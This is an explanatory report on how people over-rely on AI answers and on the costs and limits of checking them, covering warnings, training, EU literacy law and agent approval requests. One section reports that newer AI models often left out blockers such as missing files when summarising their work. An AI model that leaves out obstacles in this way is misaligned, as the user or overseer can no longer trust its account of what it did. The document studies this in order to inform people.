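Palod and colleagues found that the reasoning text and the one-sided argument both made people much more willing to accept right answers. The reasoning text left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, while the one-sided argument raised it by about four points, or about four extra judgements, since 25 people judged four wrong answers each. These figures support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that both persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but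 this result also rests on a handful of judgements.

They also report "false trust", the share of the answers a person judged correct that were wrong. It was 42 per cent for the full reasoning text, but the study deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong. If only one answer in 20 were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be about 4 per cent. A false trust figure therefore means little without knowing how often the AI was wrong.

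Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. When they rated the reasoning text as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time. Their judgements were correct in 55.8 per cent of those cases, compared with 66.7 per cent when they rated the text unhelpful. Readers may therefore need to examine an explanation more closely when it gives them a satisfying sense of understanding.

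### How far the experiments apply

Shaw and Nave's puzzles were built to mislead, so participants may have accepted the assistant's wrong answers partly because those answers were already tempting. Few questions at work are like that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) instead asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. These questions have no obvious trap, but the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong because such details rarely appear in online text. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

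In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 and 3 per cent. Across the experiments that tested rewards, participants who were not paid for accuracy answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average among participants not paid for accuracy was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Since people with access gave more answers but fewer correct ones, some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

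In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, like the summaries above search results, and the effect was about as large as before. Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether people stopped declining to answer because they trusted the AI, because a ready answer made them feel they had less to lose by committing to one, or because fluent text suppressed their doubt.

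A more serious objection is that the assistants in these studies were wrong far too often. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was nearly always wrong. By comparison, Xu and colleagues found that cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of the claims in Google's AI summaries. Participants probably brought habits formed with better tools, and accepting most answers from a usually correct assistant may be sensible, depending on how hard they are to check. If Shaw and Nave's assistant had been right nine times in ten and participants had behaved the same way, they would have got about 67 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent without it.

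However, research on automation suggests that people check a system less carefully as they come to trust it, so users of a better assistant could accept a larger share of its errors, even though they would encounter fewer. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether a usually correct AI discourages people from saying "I don't know" to the same degree.

Real users also deal with an assistant repeatedly and might learn when to doubt it. Jones and colleagues tested this with assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent, which the researchers treat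 as no real difference. Trust in the language models was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the advice by, because the questions were so hard that people in an earlier test had done no better than chance.

Low stakes are another limitation. When these researchers paid for accuracy, they offered at most 25 cents per answer, plus a lottery ticket in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. People might take more care over a patient or a court filing. Marcoccia and colleagues found that a gain or loss of 10 cents per answer made people consult the AI less. It also raised the accuracy of people with access to the AI from 11 to 16 per cent in one experiment and from 7 to 14 per cent in another, still well below the 27 per cent that people with the same incentive achieved without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues note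 that older research on automation found a similar benefit from holding people accountable for accuracy.

Money alone had a modest effect in the film experiments, while feedback alone had a large one in Jones and colleagues' conversations. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined the two, although the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Professional work often combines high stakes with slow feedback. A lawyer who files a false citation may hear nothing about it until an opponent looks it up. Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that Shaw regards the puzzle experiments as a clean demonstration of the effect, not a description of everyday use, and plans field studies in medicine, law and education.

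## What checking costs and who pays

A user who knows that an answer may be wrong can still have a good reason not to check it. Checking takes time, and most checks find no errors. Users also rarely suffer all the harm from the errors they pass on, so skipping a check can make sense for them even when it is bad for everyone else.

### The user's decision

In simple terms, a check is worth the user's trouble when

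p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the answer contains an error
- d is the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one
- L is what the user loses if the error gets through
- c is what the check costs

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. L and c must be in the same unit, such as hours of work. Suppose a manager asks a model to summarise a contract. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious mistake, and an 80 per cent chance that she would catch it by rereading the contract. If she missed it, she would need 20 hours to repair the damage. Rereading then saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 hours on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

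People seldom make this calculation, but they respond to its parts. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey checked more when a wrong answer would do more harm, which is a response to L, the loss from a wrong answer. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants were offered rewards, which in effect raised L, and they rejected more wrong advice. They also received immediate feedback, so the rewards may not be the only cause.

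For questions about voting, p was high in the autumn of 2026. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, reports on a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Looking up a deadline on an official election website takes perhaps five minutes and almost always settles the question. At an error rate of 5.9 per cent, the check is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about 85 minutes to avoid losing their vote (5 ÷ 0.059).

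The products behind the average differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. A voter who assumed the well-known chatbots were about equally reliable would have badly misjudged p.

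### Losses to other people

L includes only the user's own loss. If an error also causes other people a loss of O, the check is worth making for everyone taken together when p × d × (L + O) > c.

Suppose a programmer sends a model-written change to a volunteer software project. Testing it properly would take him two hours. There is a 10 per cent chance that the change has a serious fault, and testing would have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. If a fault gets through, he loses the equivalent of five hours in rework and embarrassment, while the project's reviewers and users lose 60 hours. Testing therefore saves him an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 hours, far less than the two hours it takes. But when everyone's losses are counted, it saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 65 = 5.2 hours. If he considers only his own time, he will rationally skip a test that the project needs.

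Many contributors care about the projects they work on, and regular contributors have a reputation to protect. Both make L larger. The problem is worst with strangers who submit something once and leave. Somebody has to read their work even to find out that it has no faults. The developers of LLVM, a set of tools for building software, call work that takes more from reviewers than it gives the project an "extractive contribution".

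Language models make this imbalance worse because they reduce the effort of producing work more than the effort of judging it. A programmer who writes a change by hand usually has to understand it, so he checks some of it as he goes. With a model, he can produce a change in minutes without understanding it, and the reviewer has to work it out instead. This is harder for her because she doesn't know what he asked for or which parts he has tested. Each may also count on the other to find mistakes, and then neither checks the change closely.

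Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, describes how hard it is for a marker to catch AI errors in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. He encouraged students to use AI in an assignment about autonomous vehicles, trained them to verify its output, and later studied the work of the 28 students, out of 72, who agreed to take part. When he first read the assignments, he overlooked several plausible inaccuracies. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. He thinks he would have missed many of the problems if he had not been doing a study. A marker with a normal workload can't spend that long on each student, so most of these errors would have gone unnoticed.

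### When errors become rare

Suppose a lawyer has a draft with 20 citations from a language model. Looking up each one takes three minutes, so looking them all up takes an hour. If 2 per cent of the model's citations are false, the chance that the draft contains at least one false citation is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If a better model gets 0.1 per cent wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent.

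| | 2% of citations false | 0.1% of citations false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false citation in 20 | 33% | 2% |
| Average checking time for each false citation found | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Loss above which the hour of checking pays | about 3 hours' work | about 50 hours' work |
| How often someone checking 20 citations a week finds a false one | every 2.5 weeks | every 50 weeks |

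These figures assume that a lookup always exposes a false citation and that citations are false independently of one another. In practice, false citations probably cluster in subjects that the training text covers thinly. Fewer drafts would then contain false citations, but those that did would contain several.

A false citation is just as damaging when it comes from the better model. A lawyer who risks a sanction or the loss of a client should still spend the hour checking, because she stands to lose much more than 50 hours' work. An analyst writing an internal memo might reasonably stop checking. Yet if 10,000 people each submit 20 unchecked citations, about 200 of the submissions will contain a false one even at the lower rate. Each person's decision not to check may be defensible, but the courts or journals that receive the work still have to find those 200 submissions.

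Finding fewer errors also discourages checking. At the higher rate, the lawyer finds an error every few weeks and is regularly reminded why she checks. At the lower rate, she may go a year without finding one and could easily conclude that the model no longer makes mistakes.

Published error rates cannot reliably replace experience. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent in one afternoon. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, and OpenAI continued to change the figures afterwards. The company said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. A rate on a developer's test depends on the questions in it, so there is no particular reason to think that Astra's rates apply to each of the lawyer's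 20 citations. If they did, the chance of at least one false citation would be 58 per cent on the original figure and 33 per cent on the revised one.

People checking for something can also miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that most of this effect disappeared when people could take back their last response, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty answers rather than failures to see the target.

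Reading a draft for mistakes resembles this kind of search, although it is slower and takes more thought. If the same thing happens with drafts, d falls along with p, and the benefit of checking shrinks faster than the error rate. Looking up a citation is different because the result is hard to overlook once the user searches. The risk is that after hundreds of sound citations, the user glances at the name and doesn't search.

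Better models may also make errors that are harder to recognise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, models with tools for searching and running programs, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. Two agents, for example, applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems when it could search the web, made subtler errors. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant research paper although the question specified different data. A reader who checked the answer against the paper would have found that they matched.

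### Cheap checks and dear checks

A check's verification burden is the time, skill and access it requires, and this varies greatly. With a legal database, a trainee can find out in a few minutes whether a cited case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the judgment, understanding what the court decided and comparing that with the claim.

Checking that a source exists catches only some of the errors. In Alimardani's study, students rarely cited nonexistent sources. More often, they cited a real source for a claim it did not contain. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source's claim was about shared autonomous taxis *combined with high-capacity public transport* in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly wrote that self-driving trucks had moved more than five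 billion tonnes of material, but dated the figure to 2021–22, a date that was not in the source.

The students' own checks may partly explain this pattern. They had practised verifying AI output, and anyone who looked up the references would have removed the invented ones before submitting, leaving only the errors that a quick lookup misses. The sample was also small, and the students used older models. But Xu and colleagues found the same fault in Google's AI summaries, so the problem is not confined to students.

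If the lawyer with 20 citations needs 15 minutes to check whether each one supports her argument, the full check takes five hours. If the model saved her four hours of research and drafting, she would have finished sooner without it. Alimardani similarly concludes that for some tasks, using AI and then verifying everything may take longer than traditional legal research. Much of legal research consists of reading sources to see what they support, so a full check repeats work that the model was supposed to replace.

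Checking a random sample of the citations is a poor way to find a single error. If one of the 20 is false and she checks five at random, she has a one-in-four chance of finding it. She would do better to look up all 20 quickly, then read the few cases on which her argument depends. This leaves some risk of error in the less important citations, which a rule to check everything does not allow.

Some answers take much less time to check than to produce. A person can confirm the solution to an equation by substituting it back, and a programmer can run a set of automatic tests in minutes. Software can also speed up other checks. A model therefore saves the most time when a quick check can settle whether the answer is right, and much less when the user has to reread everything.

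### When users lack the knowledge to check

In September 2026, Anthropic published findings from interviews with 129 people who had registered for its online courses. Sixty-two named a barrier to checking Claude's work, and the most common was a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. Some participants without technical training had let Claude lead them through software projects in which they could not tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about a garden.

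These participants were not careless. About half (51 per cent) described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test, their own data or another person. Ten described using a second AI. Many were experienced, and 63 of the 95 who said how often they used AI reported using it every day. But the interviews were voluntary and unpaid, so people with little time were less likely to take part, and the findings may understate the importance of time pressure. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among users in general.

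Expertise affects both sides of the inequality. A user who doesn't know the subject has a lower chance (d) of finding the error, and trying to learn the subject first makes her cost (c) much higher. Part of the gardener's problem was therefore the time needed to learn the subject, rather than to check the answer. People also turn to a model most readily for things they can't do themselves, so they often lack the knowledge to check the answers that most need checking.

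Anthropic recommends building a panel of knowledgeable colleagues who can take a second look. This can be efficient, since an expert may see in five minutes what would take a novice a week to learn, but it also shifts the burden of checking to the expert. If many colleagues send her work they do not understand, these five-minute checks can take up a large part of her day, and she becomes another unpaid gatekeeper.

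Even an expert can check only what she can see or already knows. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a "source barrier" that users face when a model answers without looking anything up and so gives them no source to open.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, studied a food-science chatbot that drew on a database of facts extracted from research papers. A wrong answer could come from the model misreading the facts it retrieved, from the software retrieving the wrong facts, or from an error or gap in the database. When someone asked an early version why spinach was good for gout, the software recognised "gout" but not "spinach". A table beside the answer listed the terms it had recognised, so the only sign of the failure was a missing row. They then built a display that let researchers trace an answer back to its evidence and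 repair the search. But they concluded that users cannot verify a fact that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Their two studies had only five and six participants, but this limit does not depend on the sample.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent may open dozens of files, run programs and edit documents, and the user then reads a few paragraphs about the result. Checking each statement in the summary takes fairly little work, but it doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out.

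OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation, covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the omissions among the system card's main findings. The card also found that the models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI says that instructions it added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

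Suppose an accountant asks an agent to total a year's expenses from 12 monthly files, and one file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports the total. Its arithmetic is correct and every expense it lists is real, so the accountant could compare each one with a receipt and still not discover that a month is missing. To find the error, she has to think of counting the files in the folder.

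The more work the agent does, the closer a complete check comes to doing the job again. Anthropic's participants rated their confidence in judging whether an answer was complete at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below their confidence in judging whether it was correct (3.7). Some who had missed an error began to require approval at each step of a long task, instead of reviewing only the final result. This gives the user more chances to notice a missing file, but the agent has to wait for her each time, so she saves less time than she hoped.

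### When the model is more accurate than its checker

All of these calculations assume that a check can only help, but a reviewer can also mistake a right answer for a wrong one. When the model is very accurate, checking can therefore do more harm than good.

A model that is right 98 per cent of the time gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. A reviewer who recognises 70 per cent of the wrong answers corrects 14 of them. If she also misjudges 5 per cent of the 980 right answers and replaces them with wrong ones, she introduces 49 errors, so her review raises the total from 20 to 55. With a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the errors from 300 to 125.

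The inequality therefore needs another term:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

Here f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a right answer, and H is the loss when she does. If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss and we ignore the cost of checking, her review of the model that is right 98 per cent of the time helps only if she rejects fewer than about 1.4 per cent of its right answers. Few people could be confident of staying below that rate in a difficult subject.

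There is some evidence that people reject good answers. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Goh and others, in which ChatGPT alone showed better diagnostic reasoning on complex case histories than doctors, including those who used ChatGPT. They suggest that the doctors may have resisted its reasoning even when it was right. The doctors may also have used it badly, for example by asking poor questions.

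The physics problems are a clearer example because each had a definite answer. Experts from many areas of theoretical physics contributed problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more errors. After rechecking those problems and consulting the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Astra's answer was right each time, so anyone who had overruled it in favour of the expert would have replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

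For such calculations, a general duty to "check the answer" is hard to defend if it means that someone less accurate than the model must redo the work and prefer her own result. Checking is also expensive, because a day of an expert's work costs far more than $3. Chandra and colleagues also point out that no physicist is likely to have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

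But somebody found the mistakes in the experts' solutions by comparing two answers and investigating the difference. Disagreement was a useful reason to look again, even though the model was usually right. A reviewer can do the same without trusting her own answer more than the model's. She notes where they differ, looks for the step that causes the difference, and changes the answer only if she finds an error there. This reduces f, the chance of rejecting a right answer, without requiring her to accept every answer.

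The argument for deference is also much weaker for checks that only require looking something up. A lawyer does not have to be better at law than the model to find out whether a case is in the database. If it isn't there, she may have to search a second database, but she is unlikely to reject a genuine citation by mistake. The same applies to comparing a quotation with its source, counting the files an agent used, or confirming that it used the figures in the question.

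Users also have to check what they asked for. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist must first choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a well-defined calculation, and in their experience agents are not yet good at this. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research projects and analysed 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Most failures did not come from mistakes in physics. In many cases, the agent missed the key literature, could not explain why the project was worth doing, or did not support its argument with earlier work. A reader who only rechecked the calculations would have missed these problems. In ordinary work, the equivalent might be a correct answer about the wrong state's law, or a sound plan that ignores something the client said by phone.

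Before deferring to a model, users also need evidence that it is reliable at the kind of task in question. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, but in the voting study, published within weeks of that result, Claude gave wrong or outdated information a third of the time. A physicist with good reason to accept its calculations would still have needed to look up her voter registration deadline.

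## Warnings, training and prompts to take care

Most organisations that worry about careless use try to make users more careful. They put a notice under the chat box warning that answers may be wrong, and they run training courses to make users more sceptical and teach them how to check. Some software also makes users wait, give their own answer first or approve each step, so that they look before going on. Researchers have tested all of these measures, and general warnings, which are the cheapest, have some of the weakest results.

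### General warnings

The best-known warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short case histories and chose between two diagnoses for each. Every case included signs of both diagnoses, so that neither was clearly right. The students then saw a message, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and they could change their answer. Only one of the two groups saw the warning, which was displayed prominently with the message.

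Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3 per cent of cases without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean the odds of a change were the same in both groups. Given the 15.3 per cent rate without a warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8 to 32 per cent with one. The trial found no evidence that the warning worked, but it was too small to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the rate of changes.

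These students gave the advice little weight to begin with. Researchers measure "weight of advice" by how far a person moves from their first answer towards the adviser's, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. The average here was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking experiments. The comparison is loose because students choosing between two diagnoses cannot move part of the way, as they could with a numerical estimate. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly reduce its influence further. If so, the result is weak evidence about users who trust it more.

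Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time once they had opened the chat. Part of the difference arises because many of them would have made the same mistake alone, while Kıyak and colleagues looked only at students who had already given a different answer. Suppose 54 of 100 people would choose the tempting wrong answer unaided, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and 15 per cent of the other 46 switch to it when an assistant recommends it. Only about seven people change their minds, but about 61 of the 100 end up with the assistant's answer.

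That still leaves a gap between 61 and 80 per cent. The medical students knew something about the subject and had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice. Someone who opens the chat first may not have formed an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, argue that experiments can artificially inflate over-reliance by showing advice alongside the question, because participants have less reason to engage with the task.

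Their own experiment gives warnings a little more support. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering, each participant saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. A control group saw the plain advice.

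Bo and colleagues found that these measures reduced over-reliance but usually also made people reject good advice. Only the disclaimer made participants better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that a search engine would not easily solve, so the disclaimer probably worked by making people think again rather than check a source.

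Reducing over-reliance can do more harm than good when the model is usually right. Suppose an assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a user accepts all the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. If a warning makes her reject a tenth of those answers at random, on average she avoids 0.8 wrong answers and loses nine right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 11 times as much harm as losing a right one. If she checks the answers she doubts instead of rejecting them, she loses only the time it takes.

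A notice that appears under every answer contains no information about the particular answer, so it doesn't help users who already know that models make mistakes to find them. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read AI-generated misinformation. Participants became more skeptical of AI in general, but the specific false claims influenced them about as much as before.

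Advertising may also weaken a warning, since the organisation that posts the warning usually promotes the same product as reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. A user who has read such a claim has less reason to take a small-print warning seriously.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

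Some models used to add warnings to their medical answers, but this has become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from the 2022 generation and 0.97 per cent from the 2025 generation.

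The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as that it was not qualified to give medical advice, and not suggestions to see a doctor. They also used the models through developers' interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chatbot's website. A patient using the website could therefore have seen cautions that these figures leave out.

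Even in 2022, disclaimers were rare where an error was most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and to adapt it to the seriousness of the question. The medical students' trial gives little reason to expect much from putting a disclaimer in every answer. Adapting it is more promising, because a warning that appears mainly on risky answers helps readers decide which ones to check. Models that interpret medical images already did this to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo gave a disclaimer for 34 per cent of all mammograms and 52 per cent of those in the most suspicious category.

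### Training

A course can do more than a notice because it can show people typical errors and give them practice in finding them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

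Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary diagnostic resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 doctors and planted errors in those for three of the six cases for the other 22. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research.

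Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent in the group given advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

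These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, its doctors correctly diagnosed about 62 per cent of the altered cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). They therefore avoided the planted error in most of those cases, either by rejecting it or by not consulting ChatGPT.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training, including critical evaluation, did not make wrong advice harmless. Because both groups had received the training, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse with the same flawed advice or just as badly. It also does not show how the doctors would have done without ChatGPT, because everyone had access to it.

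The law students whom Armin Alimardani taught at Wollongong had more specific preparation. He writes in LSJ that they spent several sessions practising writing prompts, recognising AI's limitations and verifying its output, and received feedback. They also had to submit a reflection on how they had used AI. Several still broke the guidelines. According to the abstract of his article *Borderline disaster*, "a notable portion" of the students submitted fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated information.

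Alimardani proposes "verification drift" as a possible explanation. A user starts out cautious, knowing that the model makes mistakes and that she should check its output. But the text is polished and sounds authoritative, and its false details are mixed with accurate ones, so she gradually comes to trust it and checking begins to seem unnecessary. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* quotes him as saying that students should not bear the blame, since experienced lawyers who know about hallucinations have made the same mistake.

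The idea fits other evidence about fluent text, but Alimardani did not observe the drift. He read finished assignments, and the same errors could come from students who ran out of time, never meant to check, or checked only that the source existed. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to record what students checked as they worked and ask them at several points how confident they were. His study also had no untrained group for comparison.

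If drift does occur, a general reminder at the start of a task will wear off by the time the user needs it. Alimardani compares the remedy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A lawyer could similarly decide, before she reads the draft, which citations and figures to look up, so that its tone has less influence on her decision. Alimardani also recommends studying real cases in which lawyers filed fabricated material, and offering practical courses rather than guidelines alone. Universities can instead redesign assignments so that less depends on the student's care.

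Results from other teaching are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Courses also usually end before users meet the errors that matter in their own work, so the teacher cannot give immediate feedback on those errors. Such feedback, together with rewards, made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective.

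### The duty to train staff in the European Union

European law nevertheless relies partly on training. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed an AI-literacy duty since 2 February 2025. The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work.

The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required these organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating AI on their behalf. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, replaced that text. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

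Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider users' knowledge and experience, the context in which those users will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. But the article now states that organisations do not have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and both the Commission and the member states must help organisations comply.

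An independent guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly exaggerates the difference, because the old article required only an organisation's best efforts. But it did set a goal for judging those efforts, a sufficient level of literacy. Lawmakers explained that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

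The change is easier to defend because nobody knows much about which training works. A regulator would struggle to say whether the 20-hour course in Pakistan had produced a "sufficient" level of literacy. But under the new wording an employer can presumably comply by running a reasonable course, even if staff check no more of the output afterwards than before.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can make it harder for users to accept an answer automatically, instead of telling them to be careful. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions. The software may delay its answer, or require users to give their own first.

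Answering first gives the user something to compare with the advice, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 participants making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were also more easily misled in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

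A first answer can also make people too stubborn. Suppose a student is right 60 per cent of the time, a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and each question has two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, the model is right in about 86 per cent of the cases where they disagree:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

The students in Kıyak and colleagues' study changed their answers in only 15 per cent of disagreements. A student who did that with a good adviser would lose most of the benefit of the advice. But the cases in the study were ambiguous, so the students may have had good reason to keep their diagnoses.

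Friction also takes time. Bo and colleagues' implied answers, which participants had to work out from the advice, led people to rely better on their own judgement in both tasks, but took them significantly longer. Much everyday use also does not consist of separate decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most measures against over-reliance come from research on decisions, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption. Someone who wants a model to draft a report will not agree to write it herself first, but she could spend two minutes noting the main points and approximate totals she expects, then compare the draft with her notes.

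### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents have made approval requests a very common form of friction. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, the programmer may have to approve the action. This is the simplest form of keeping a human in the loop, and it may happen dozens of times a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. The figure also covers only the requests that users still see. About 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

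Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people notice a bad request. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester had only one dangerous command to find, and people doing visual searches also miss items more often when they are rare.

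The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they may have looked less closely than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve more than half of them.

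In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than trust. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as her considered preferences.

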